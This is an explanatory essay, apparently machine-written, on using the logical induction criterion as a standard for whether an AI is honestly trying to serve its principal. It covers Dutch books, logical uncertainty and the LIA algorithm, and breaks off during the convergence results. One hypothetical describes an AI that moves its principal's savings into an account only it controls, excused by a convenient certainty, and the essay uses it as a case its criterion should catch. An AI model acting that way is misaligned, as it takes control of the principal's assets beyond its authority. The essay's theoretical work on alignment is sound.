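# Unexploitable credences as a test of whether an AI is honestly trying: the logical induction criterion

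## Why a definition of trying needs a standard for beliefs

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or group it serves, wants it to do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its best-known form in 2018. An agent that tries to bring something about acts on what it expects its actions to do, so a definition of trying needs some account of which expectations are acceptable. One candidate is the logical induction criterion, which comes from the study of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the criterion as a betting test. Very roughly, nobody who computes efficiently should be able to make unlimited money, at limited risk, by betting against the reasoner's probabilities.

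*Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes three concepts that researchers call "AI alignment" and argues that work that advances one can set back another. Christiano uses the word narrowly, to describe an AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who learns more about the principal becomes a better assistant without becoming better aligned in this sense.

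He also meant the definition *de dicto*, meaning that the AI aims at "whatever my principal wants", even if it is wrong about what that is. On a *de re* reading, it would have to aim at the particular thing the principal does want. Christiano's example is an AI that thinks its principal likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when the principal prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do what the principal wanted and had a fact wrong. It could also misunderstand an instruction or overlook a bad side effect and still count as aligned. Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise and expected a sharper concept to replace it.

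Decision theory offers one way to sharpen it. In the simplest model of choice, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use as their starting point, an agent has a function that gives every available action a score, and it takes the action with the highest score. Here the score is expected utility. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An expectation is an average over the ways the world might be, with each possibility weighted by the agent's credence in it. If U(a, w) is how good action a would be for the principal in a world w, and P(w) is the AI's credence that w is the actual world, then

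E[U(a)] = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(a, w),

and the AI that is trying to serve its principal picks the action a for which E[U(a)] is largest. The utility U belongs to the principal. The expectation E belongs to the AI. Since the AI may be unsure what the principal likes, facts about her tastes are among the things on which the worlds differ, and this keeps the reading de dicto.

In the shopping example, suppose the right fruit has a utility of 10 for the principal and the wrong fruit has none, and the AI's credence that she likes apples is 0.8. Buying apples then has an expected utility of 8, and buying oranges 2. If the AI can phone her first, it will be sure to buy the right fruit, but the nuisance lowers the utility by 1. Phoning therefore has an expected utility of 9, so the AI should phone. At a credence of 0.95, buying apples without phoning has an expected utility of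 9.5, so it should not phone. Christiano wanted aligned systems to decide when to ask in this way, by weighing how much the choice matters against their own confidence and the annoyance of the question. The more confident AI may still buy apples for someone who wanted oranges, and by this formula it would have done nothing wrong.

### Any action fits some belief

The formula does not restrict P. For almost any action, however harmful, there is a world in which it serves the principal better than every alternative would. An AI with credence 1 in that world maximises expected utility by taking the action. Suppose an AI moves its principal's savings into an account that only it controls. If it is certain that her bank will fail tonight and that no other account is safe, the transfer is the best thing it could do for her. The same argument covers a long series of such acts, because the AI's complete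 plan of behaviour can be treated as a single action. The only exceptions are actions that do worse than some alternative in every world under consideration. There are hardly any of these, because the worlds differ both in what each action causes and in what the principal wants.

So a definition that says only "maximises the principal's utility in expectation" excludes almost nothing. Looking inside the AI to check whether it really has the credences that excuse its behaviour would help only somewhat. The AI might sincerely believe in the bank failure because its training happened to reward convenient beliefs. It would then meet the definition on the same terms as the assistant who guessed wrong about fruit. Most people would want to separate the two cases. They differ in how the beliefs came about and how well they respond to evidence, but the definition doesn't take either into account.

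A model in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much an agent's beliefs matter. A principal decides whether to delegate a choice to an agent that shares her payoffs exactly and maximises expected payoff under its own beliefs. The world is in state a or state b, and she gives each a credence of 0.5. One option has a payoff of 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other has the reverse. If she chooses for herself, her expected payoff is 0. The agent has credence 0.8 in a when a is true and 0.9 in b when b is true, so it picks the winning option in both states, and delegation gives her a payoff of 1. If the agent's two sets of credences are swapped, so that it favours b when a is true and a when b is true, it picks the losing option in both states. Delegation then gives her a payoff of −1, even though the agent still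 shares her payoffs and still maximises expected payoff under its beliefs.

Herrmann and colleagues also report a general theorem from earlier work on deference to experts. Under this theorem, a principal should be willing to hand over any decision at all to an agent if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t as well. They add that principals are rarely in a position to trust anything this much. But the theorem sets a condition on the principal's opinion of the agent, and a definition of trying needs a condition on the agent's own credences.

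### Coherence and the bookmaker

Requiring all of an agent's beliefs to be true would rule out honest mistakes. The buyer of apples would fail, and alignment would again mean getting everything right. Philosophers and statisticians have long offered a milder standard, coherence, which requires an agent's credences to obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives these laws: no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate credences.

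The standard argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it treats a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.51 in a claim should think 51 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together lose it money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example in which an agent has credence 0.51 that S is true and also 0.51 that S is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for a total of 1.02 dollars. Exactly one bet will win and pay 1 dollar, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not S is true. If both credences were 0.49, the bookmaker could instead buy both bets from the agent for 98 cents and collect 1 dollar, so the agent is safe from a sure loss only if the two credences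 sum to 1.

The same is true of any violation of the laws of probability: it allows a bookmaker to construct a Dutch book. By a converse theorem from 1955, coherent credences allow none, given some restrictions on which bets count. Two objections are that an agent is free to refuse the bets and that it may never meet a bookmaker sharp enough to offer them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes both seriously. They weaken the argument if it is a warning about losing money, but they have less force against the reading Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind, in which the sure loss is a symptom of inconsistency. The agent in the example is inconsistent because it prices a package at 1.02 dollars when it can see that the package is worth 1 dollar.

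Coherence is too weak a standard for honest trying, because the AI that emptied the savings account can be coherent. If it is certain that the bank will fail and its other credences fit that certainty, then by the converse theorem no bookmaker can be sure of taking its money. Coherence governs how credences fit together, but it lets an agent start from almost any opinion about the physical world. To catch this AI, one would have to compare its credences with what happens over time, as banks that it expected to fail stay open.

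### The remote digit of pi

On matters of logic, coherence errs in the opposite direction by ruling out reasonable beliefs. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan asks for the 10^100th digit of pi. He suggests that most people would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible digit. The laws of probability forbid this answer, even though it is hard to see what better one anyone could give.

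Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a nearer digit. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose D is true. Then 1+1=2 implies D, because any truth of arithmetic implies every other. If a claim A implies a claim B, a coherent agent's credence in B is at least as high as its credence in A, because it equals the credence in A plus the credence that B is true without A, which can't be negative. So a coherent agent is at least as sure of D as it is that 1+1=2. If D is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the credence in D has to be 0. A coherent agent therefore can't have a credence of 1/10 in D, whether D is true or false.

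The bookmaker argument leads to the same result. Suppose the agent has credence 0.1 in D and will therefore buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays 1 dollar if D is true. If D is true, the bookmaker buys the bet and the agent loses 90 cents. If D is false, the bookmaker sells the bet and the agent loses 10 cents. In each case the loss was certain from the start, in the sense that arithmetic could not have come out otherwise. But the bookmaker must have computed the digit to know whether to buy or sell. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, an agent must be safe from those who know all of mathematics, which requires knowing as much as they do. Knowing every logical consequence of what one knows is called logical omniscience.

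The test even favours agents that overstate their certainty, which makes it a very poor standard of honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone has to post odds on a claim that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which, any middling credence leaves them open to a Dutch book. A credence of 0 or 1 at least has a chance of being right. So an agent that reports its ignorance accurately always fails the test, while one that picks an answer at random and declares itself certain sometimes passes.

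Probability theory was developed to handle empirical uncertainty, which differs from logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, your uncertainty is empirical, and you can't remove it without looking at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, your uncertainty is logical, because you already have all the information and lack only the time to work through it. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising credences after seeing the coin, but not for revising them halfway through a calculation, because a coherent agent would have known the answer before starting.

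Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game will respond to a given input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it and cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. She therefore lacks the set of complete hypotheses that standard Bayesian reasoning starts with and narrows down as evidence arrives.

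An AI at work is in Emmy's position, and much of what it needs to know to serve its principal is logical. It can read every line of a program and still be unsure whether the program ever deletes a file it should keep. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes an agent that must judge, before anyone has a proof either way, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. In both cases E[U(a)] depends on credences about logical facts. If only coherent credences count as reasonable, then no real system counts as trying.

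### Between omniscience and anything goes

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised the difficulty against his own work. A person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking answered him in 1967 and began by conceding that the problem is entirely general.

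An agent cannot in general tell how close it is to coherence, which is a problem for the view that real agents should come as close to that ideal as their time allows. No mechanical procedure determines, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth, so an agent with credence below 1 in some sentence may have no way to find out whether that is a fault. Finite cases can be hard too. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asks whether a given set of credences in finitely many propositions, with known logical relations, allows a Dutch book. If the bookmaker may combine only a fixed number of propositions, the check is feasible. Pairs are enough to expose an agent with credence 0.51 in both S and its negation, and triples expose one that is sure of A, sure that A implies B, and doubtful of B. With no limit on the combinations, checking for full coherence is NP-complete, which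 puts it among the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level.

That conclusion rests on an unproven assumption. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly verify. It remains open, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Suppose a principal asks an AI to choose a cipher for records that must stay secret for thirty years. A fast general method for solving such problems would break much of the encryption now in use, so the AI needs some credence that such a method exists. If P ≠ NP can be proved from axioms the AI accepts, coherence requires the AI to be certain of it today, before anyone has found the proof. If nothing constrains the AI's expectations, it can be as sure as it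 likes of either answer and call the resulting choice its best effort.

Hacking proposed enlarging the set of possibilities, so that a loss counts against an agent only if it occurs in every situation the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Someone who has not computed a digit of pi may then have credence 1/10 that it is a 7, because they have not ruled out either answer. This removes the demand for omniscience, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this type leave open what the credences should be *before* the proof arrives. Suppose an agent has credence 0.95 that each digit of pi it has not yet computed is a 7, and divides the remaining 0.05 among the other nine possible digits. Its credences about each digit sum to 1, and Hacking's standard allows them because the agent has not ruled out the situations in which its bets would win. But sevens make up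 only about a tenth of the digits that people have computed, so even someone who is bad at arithmetic could make a large profit by betting against 7 at every position and waiting for the digits to be computed.

That bettor knows far less than the omniscient bookmaker but is better than Hacking's rule at finding the fault. The standard therefore has to specify which bettors an honest agent must withstand, so that the agent is excused for not knowing whether P equals NP but still held accountable for its sevens.

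## The criterion: no efficient trader can make unlimited money

Philosophers and statisticians had been looking for such a standard since the middle of the twentieth century. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience and suggested a looser condition that a limited reasoner could satisfy. Savage wanted probability theory to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Hacking loosened the bookmaker test in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). The philosopher Ellery Eells returned to the problem in 1990. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit him with noting that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent doesn't know to make a Dutch book. Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution but shared the hope behind it that an agent who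 is nearly safe from bookmakers will also reason nearly well.

The logical induction criterion keeps Hacking's idea that a loss counts only in situations that are still open. It also limits the bookmaker's computing power and lets the betting go on forever. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a bookmaker a trader. A sequence of prices meets the criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits those prices.

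### Prices, theorems and open worlds

The agent publishes its credences each day, where a "day" is a step in its reasoning. On day n, its credence in each sentence A of some formal language is a price P_n(A), a fraction between 0 and 1, at which anyone may buy or sell shares in A. A share pays 1 dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. Traders may also sell shares they don't own, receiving the price now and owing 1 dollar if A is true.

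Having the agent write down its credences as a list of prices separates what it believes today from what it could work out with more time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the sum of a long row of ones is even. Anyone who can count can settle it, but few people know the answer before counting.

The deductive process supplies the agent with proven statements. Formally, it is a series of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, that a computer program can generate, with each set containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database. A good agent puts a high price on a theorem long before the process proves it.

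A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n a world is still open if it makes everything in D_n true and is consistent with the ordinary meaning of "not", "and", "or" and "if". These are the only requirements. They treat a statement about one digit of pi, or one that begins "there is a number such that", as an unanalysed unit. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 therefore stays open until the deductive process produces something that excludes it. The requirements have to be this weak because a limited agent must be able to check them. For any finite list of sentences, the agent can go through all the combinations of true and false and strike out those that conflict with D_n.

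*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that a framework of this kind ignores the inner structure of sentences, so nothing in it links "3 has property F" to "some number has property F". The worlds do ignore this structure, but the deductive process can make up for it. For arithmetic, Garrabrant and colleagues require the process to output the axioms of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". "If 3 has property F, then some number has it" is then a theorem, and once the process outputs it, every world that violates it is ruled out.

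A deeper objection in the same work is that the criterion depends on a chosen theory and gives no reason to believe that theory. This seems right, because if the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent but false, an agent can meet the criterion and end up certain of falsehoods. So the criterion tests how well an agent reasons from its source of proofs, and someone else has to vouch for the source. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the source could also output observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so that a single set of prices would cover both logical and physical facts.

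### What a trader may do

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a rule that takes the prices up to and including day n and returns an order, which lists how many shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences. A negative number means a sale. If the order is for x_i shares of the sentence A_i at price p_i, then in a world W the trade is worth

the sum, over all i, of x_i × (W(A_i) − p_i),

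where W(A_i) is 1 if A_i is true in W and 0 if it is false. Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of A at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of B at 30 cents. It pays 60 cents on balance. The trade is worth 2.40 dollars if only A is true, 40 cents if both are true, −60 cents if neither is, and −2.60 dollars if only B is.

A trader can make money without having any opinion about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in an amount equal to the difference. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 40 cents and sells a tenth of a share at 50. The two sentences have the same truth value in every open world, so the trader gains 1 cent whatever the sentence is about. To keep this trader from making unlimited money, an agent must bring the two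 prices together.

A strategy must respond continuously to prices, so that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. In practice, a strategy is a formula that combines prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing in a way that keeps the divisor from being less than 1.

The restriction is there because today's orders depend on today's prices, and the agent will want to take those orders into account when it sets the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show what can go wrong with a sentence C that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of C if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. The agent then loses money whatever price it sets. At 49 cents, for example, C is true and the trader gains 51 cents, while at 50 cents, C is false and the trader gains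 50 cents from the share it sold.

A continuous version of this trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and moves steadily from one to the other in between. At 50 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the agent has a safe price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision. The trader can see the prices, but it can't make a large bet depend on an arbitrarily small difference in price.

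The last restriction is on computing time. A trader is efficiently computable if some program, given the number n, writes out the strategy for day n within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. On day 1,000, a trader limited to n² steps can use up to a million steps. A method that needs 2^n steps is not allowed, and on the same day it would take a number of steps with 302 digits.

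### When a trader exploits the prices

Let T_1, T_2 and so on be the trades that a trader actually makes at the agent's prices. In a world W, its worth after day n is W(T_1 + ... + T_n), the sum of the worths of its trades so far. Take this number for every day and for every world that is open on that day:

{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, ... and W is open on day n }.

The trader exploits the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

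In the simplest example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the proof appears on day 10. After day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and "1+1=2" is still false in some open worlds, so the trader's lowest possible worth is −$4.50. On day 10 it buys a tenth share and the proof rules out those worlds, so it owns $10 worth of shares that cost $5. It then gains 50 cents a day in every open world. Its worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the agent.

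A trader can also make money on sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader spends 5 dollars on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents. Before "A or B" is proved, both A and B might be false, and the trader could lose all 5 dollars. After the proof, at least one of them is true in every open world, so at least ten of the shares are worth 1 dollar each. The trader is then at least 5 dollars ahead, or 15 if both are true. If the agent keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit the agent by repeating the purchase every day, even though the deductive process will never settle whether A or B is true.

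The lower bound in the definition limits how much the trader can risk. Without it, reckless gambling would count as exploitation. For example, a trader could bet on unpredictable digits at fair prices and double its stake after every loss. Each win would recover its losses and add a small profit, so its winnings would grow without limit, but a long enough losing streak could put it in debt by any amount. No reasonable prices could stop such a trader from occasionally being ahead, so it would be unfair to hold that against the agent.

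A trader exploits the agent only if its gains are unlimited, so a trader that makes a million dollars and then stops does not count. The gains must be unlimited because a program can have any finite list of facts written into it. For each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi, for example, there is a very simple trader that bets on that value from the first day. One of the ten is right, although nobody knows which. If a finite profit were enough, the agent would have to price this digit and every other digit correctly immediately, and the test would again require omniscience. To make unlimited money from mathematical facts, a trader needs a method that keeps finding good bets.

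Under this criterion, only one of the two agents from the previous section fails. Suppose the first agent's credence that P ≠ NP is 0.97 and a proof appears on day 10,000. A trader that has bought one share every day has then made 3 cents a share, or 300 dollars. If the price is 1 from that day on, the trader makes no further profit, and the agent has not failed. The agent with credence 0.95 in a 7 at each new digit of pi does fail. A trader can sell one share a day in "the nth digit is a 7" for 95 cents. If the deductive process computes each digit a day later, and a tenth of the digits are sevens, the trader keeps the 95 cents nine times out of ten and loses 5 cents the tenth time. The trader gains an average of 85 cents a day for as long as the agent keeps that credence, and the strategy takes almost no computation.

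A trader exploits the agent if its losses are limited even in its worst open world and its gains are unlimited in its best. Suppose the deductive process never proves or refutes a sentence, but the sentence's price halves every day, starting at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than 1 dollar in total and owns n shares after n days. Some worlds in which the sentence is true stay open forever, and in those worlds the trader's worth grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the agent even though its shares never pay out. This means an agent can fail by becoming too sure of something that remains open, as well as by missing something that others can prove.

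### Prices that one known trader cannot beat

Coherence is a bad standard for real agents because none of them can meet it. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that a computer program can meet the new criterion. For every deductive process, there is a program whose prices no efficiently computable trader exploits. They also give such a program, which they call LIA, for "logical induction algorithm".

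Its central idea has a precursor in the theory of forecasting. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), describe a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares he will buy if the price is p. Forecaster sees the function and announces a price. Reality then announces the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p). The theorem is that Forecaster can always keep Skeptic from gaining anything, by the following rule:

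- if S(p) is 0 at some price p, announce that price;
- if S is positive at every price, announce 1;
- if S is negative at every price, announce 0.

Because S is continuous, it can't go from positive to negative without passing through 0, so one of these cases must apply. Suppose S(p) = 3 − 5p. Skeptic would buy 2 shares at a price of 0.2 and sell 1.5 shares at 0.9. At 0.6 he does nothing, so Forecaster announces 0.6 and Skeptic gains nothing. If S(p) = 2 − p, Skeptic wants to buy at any price, so Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic then buys one share for 1 dollar. He breaks even if the event happens and loses his dollar if it doesn't.

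The result matters because a betting strategy can test forecasts. If Skeptic starts with 1 dollar, never risks more than he has, and grows rich, that is evidence that the forecasts were bad. Vovk and colleagues show that, for any continuous test of this sort, the rule produces forecasts that pass it, no matter what Reality does. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a 2004 version of the lemma for more general outcomes and presents it as the counterpart of an earlier lemma by Leonid Levin about tests of randomness.

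Vovk and colleagues also tested the method with a Skeptic that bets against poorly calibrated forecasts. They found the safe price in each round by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a classical rule that estimates the chance of a 1 from the share of 1s so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones then followed, the forecasts rose again but stayed around 0.5 for a while.

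Continuity plays the same role in this game as it does for the sentence C. The statistician Philip Dawid had imagined a Reality that produces a 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. Any definite forecast fails a sharp test against this Reality. But the defensive forecasts settle ever closer to 0.5, and an observer who can read them only to finite precision can't detect that they are wrong. In another version of the method, which doesn't need continuity, Forecaster draws the forecast at random and Skeptic may react to it as abruptly as he likes. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this version from the continuous one by smoothing out Skeptic's jumps, and shows that for a yes-or-no outcome Forecaster needs to randomise between at most two values.

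LIA has to set many prices at once, and an order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with Brouwer's fixed point theorem. In the form they need, it says that if a continuous rule takes every list of numbers between 0 and 1 to another such list, then it leaves at least one list unchanged. Their rule adjusts each price by the trader's order:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader buys at the old prices,

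with any result above 1 cut down to 1 and any result below 0 raised to 0. At a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged, only three things can be true of a sentence. The trader may place no order for it. It may be buying at a price of 1, which can't make a profit because a share never pays more than 1 dollar. Or it may be selling at a price of 0, which can't make a profit either. So the trader gains nothing in any world.

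For the single sentence with S(p) = 3 − 5p, the rule takes p to 3 − 4p, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the price it leaves unchanged is again 0.6. Applying the rule repeatedly does not lead to this price. Starting from 0.5, for example, it gives 1, then 0, and keeps alternating between them forever. The theorem guarantees that a safe list of prices exists, but the agent still has to search for it.

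LIA searches for prices with a component called MarketMaker. The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker approximates it. On day n it tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. It can check each list because the strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. The search always ends because the strategy is continuous, so any prices close enough to the exact solution will do. The trader's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market.

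### From one trader to all of them

MarketMaker protects the agent from a single trader whose strategy it is given, but the criterion covers infinitely many traders. The natural remedy is to merge them all into one trader and give that to MarketMaker. Their orders can't just be added up, because a bad trader's losses can cancel a good trader's gains. If one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their sum makes nothing, so MarketMaker could set prices that let the first trader keep making money without limit.

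LIA therefore has a second part, Budgeter, which limits each trader's losses. For a budget of b dollars, it scales down the trader's order whenever the full order could take the trader's worth below −b in some open world. Suppose the budget is 5 dollars and, in the worst open world, the trader has already lost 3. If today's order could lose another 4 dollars in that world, Budgeter halves the order so that it can lose at most the remaining 2. Because the full order could have exceeded the budget, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that never comes close to losing b dollars. A trader that exploits the agent has, by definition, some limit to its losses, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter never changes its orders.

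The third part, TradingFirm, merges the traders. It starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders. This list can be built by going through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial, running the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows, and counting the result as "no trade" if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Trader number k joins the firm on day k. Because the right budget for each trader can't be known in advance, the firm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget b, and it multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).

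These weights limit the firm's total losses to 2 dollars, because the copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to 2 dollars over all k and b. But the firm's gains are unlimited if any one trader's gains are. Suppose the third trader on the list exploits the agent with a budget of 4 dollars. Its weight is 2^−7, or 1/128, so by the time it has made 1,280,000 dollars, the firm has made 10,000 dollars from it and lost at most 2 dollars on all the others. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the agent's prices, TradingFirm exploits them too.

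The algorithm then consists of one step, repeated every day:

prices on day n = MarketMaker(the strategy of TradingFirm for day n, all earlier prices).

On day n, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to compute a trading strategy, which is a rule that takes that day's prices as input. MarketMaker then finds prices at which this strategy gains at most 2^−n dollars, and those prices become the agent's credences for the day. If some efficient trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would as well. But TradingFirm makes less than 1 dollar in total, so no efficient trader exploits them, and the credences meet the criterion.

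*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* restates this argument in terms of a market, in which the agent's prices are arbitrarily close to an equilibrium for the combined trader. An equilibrium pools the traders' views, as an example with two traders shows. At price p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares of a sentence and the second orders 0.3 − p, so the first places no order at a price of 0.9 and the second places none at 0.3. With a budget of 1 dollar each, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. The combined order is (0.9 − p)/4 + (0.3 − p)/8, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price, the first trader buys a twentieth of a share and the second sells a twentieth. The agent's credence of 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, with twice as much weight on 0.9.

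This differs from defensive forecasting mainly in how bets are settled. In the game of Vovk and colleagues, Reality settles every bet at the end of the round, so Skeptic's capital is always a definite number. A sentence of arithmetic may take years to settle, or may never be settled, so a trader's worth depends on which open world one looks at. Budgeter has to check all of these worlds, so it needs the deductive process, while MarketMaker does not.

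### The cost, and the choice of traders

To protect itself from traders, LIA runs the first n programs on its list on day n, each within its own time limit, and then tests candidate lists of prices. If the day's orders involve 20 sentences, it has about a million combinations of true and false to check for each candidate list. Even if whole cents were precise enough, there would be about 10^40 candidate lists. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as abysmal and say the algorithm isn't intended for practical use. Exact figures would depend on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which they leave open.

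A cleverer algorithm could reduce the computation required, but never to the level the traders use. If an agent's prices were efficiently computable, a trader could compute today's price for a sentence like C before placing any order. If the price was going to be below 50 cents, C would be true and the trader would order one share. Otherwise C would be false and it would order the sale of one share. The order is fixed in advance and doesn't react to the market, so it satisfies the continuity requirement. The trader could repeat this with a new sentence of the same kind for each day, waiting until the deductive process had settled each bet before placing another. It would exploit the agent, making at least 50 cents per bet and never risking more than 1 dollar. An agent can therefore meet the criterion only against traders with less computing power than it has. The same argument shows that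 no computable agent is safe from every computable trader, so some limit on the traders is unavoidable.

The limit on traders' running time is a matter of choice. Garrabrant and colleagues use polynomial time because it has convenient mathematical properties. For example, a trader that runs another efficient trader as part of its program is still efficient. The shorter 2017 paper says that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The same construction would work if one admitted only traders that run in time proportional to n. The agent would then need less computation but would miss patterns that take longer to find. Admitting more powerful traders would have the opposite effect. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying this on a small scale, with very simple traders, a narrow subject, and standard approximation methods in place of the exhaustive search. They say that whether such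 a system would learn logical patterns well is an empirical question.

A weak set of traders can let through unreasonable credences, as an example from Vovk and colleagues shows. Suppose Skeptic tests only whether the forecasts are right on average, so the number of shares he orders doesn't depend on the price. Forecaster can pass this test without ever expressing doubt, by announcing 1 if events have so far happened more often than he forecast and 0 if they have happened less often. His total error never exceeds 1, so his average error approaches zero as the rounds continue. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, he claims certainty every time and is wrong about half the time. Adding one trader that sells when the price is near 1 and buys when it is near 0 is enough to catch him.

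## Convergence, timely learning and calibration

The logical induction criterion covers every trader that runs in polynomial time, so it rules out many bad patterns of belief at once. Garrabrant and colleagues call any sequence of prices that meets the criterion a logical inductor. In most of their proofs about logical inductors, they suppose that the prices lack some good property and describe an efficient trader that could exploit them as a result. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the prices must have the property. The results hold for any agent that meets the criterion, whether or not it uses LIA, provided that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and the process eventually rules out exactly those worlds that contradict them.

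### Prices settle down

The most basic result is convergence. For every sentence A, the price P_n(A) approaches a fixed number P_∞(A) as n grows. This number is the agent's limiting credence in A.

Suppose the price of A never settled. Then for some level p and margin e, the price would fall below p − e and rise above p + e infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was below p − e and sell it once the price was above p + e. If p is 50 cents and e is 10 cents, the trader buys below 40 cents and sells above 60 cents, making more than 20 cents each round. It doesn't need to estimate whether A is true, because its profit comes only from the difference in price.

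The actual proof needs a more careful trader. Orders must respond continuously to prices, so the trader begins to buy when the price drops below p − e/2 and reaches a full share only at p − e. It sells just as gradually above p + e/2. This halves the profit it can count on, to 10 cents a round in the example. The trader must also limit its stake. If it bought a share on every cheap day, it might buy 10 shares before the price rose, then 100 before the next rise, then 1,000. Each round would eventually make money, but the possible losses along the way would have no limit, so this would not be exploitation. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share, so its worth never falls below −p dollars, and its cash still grows forever.

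An agent that meets the criterion may change its mind about P ≠ NP many times, but its credence can't keep swinging by a fixed amount forever.

The limiting credences also fit together. They form a probability distribution over the worlds that are consistent with the axioms, and P_∞(A) is the probability that A is true in such a world. By a result that Haim Gaifman published in 1964, it is enough to show three things:

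- if the axioms prove A, then P_∞(A) = 1;
- if the axioms refute A, then P_∞(A) = 0;
- if the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

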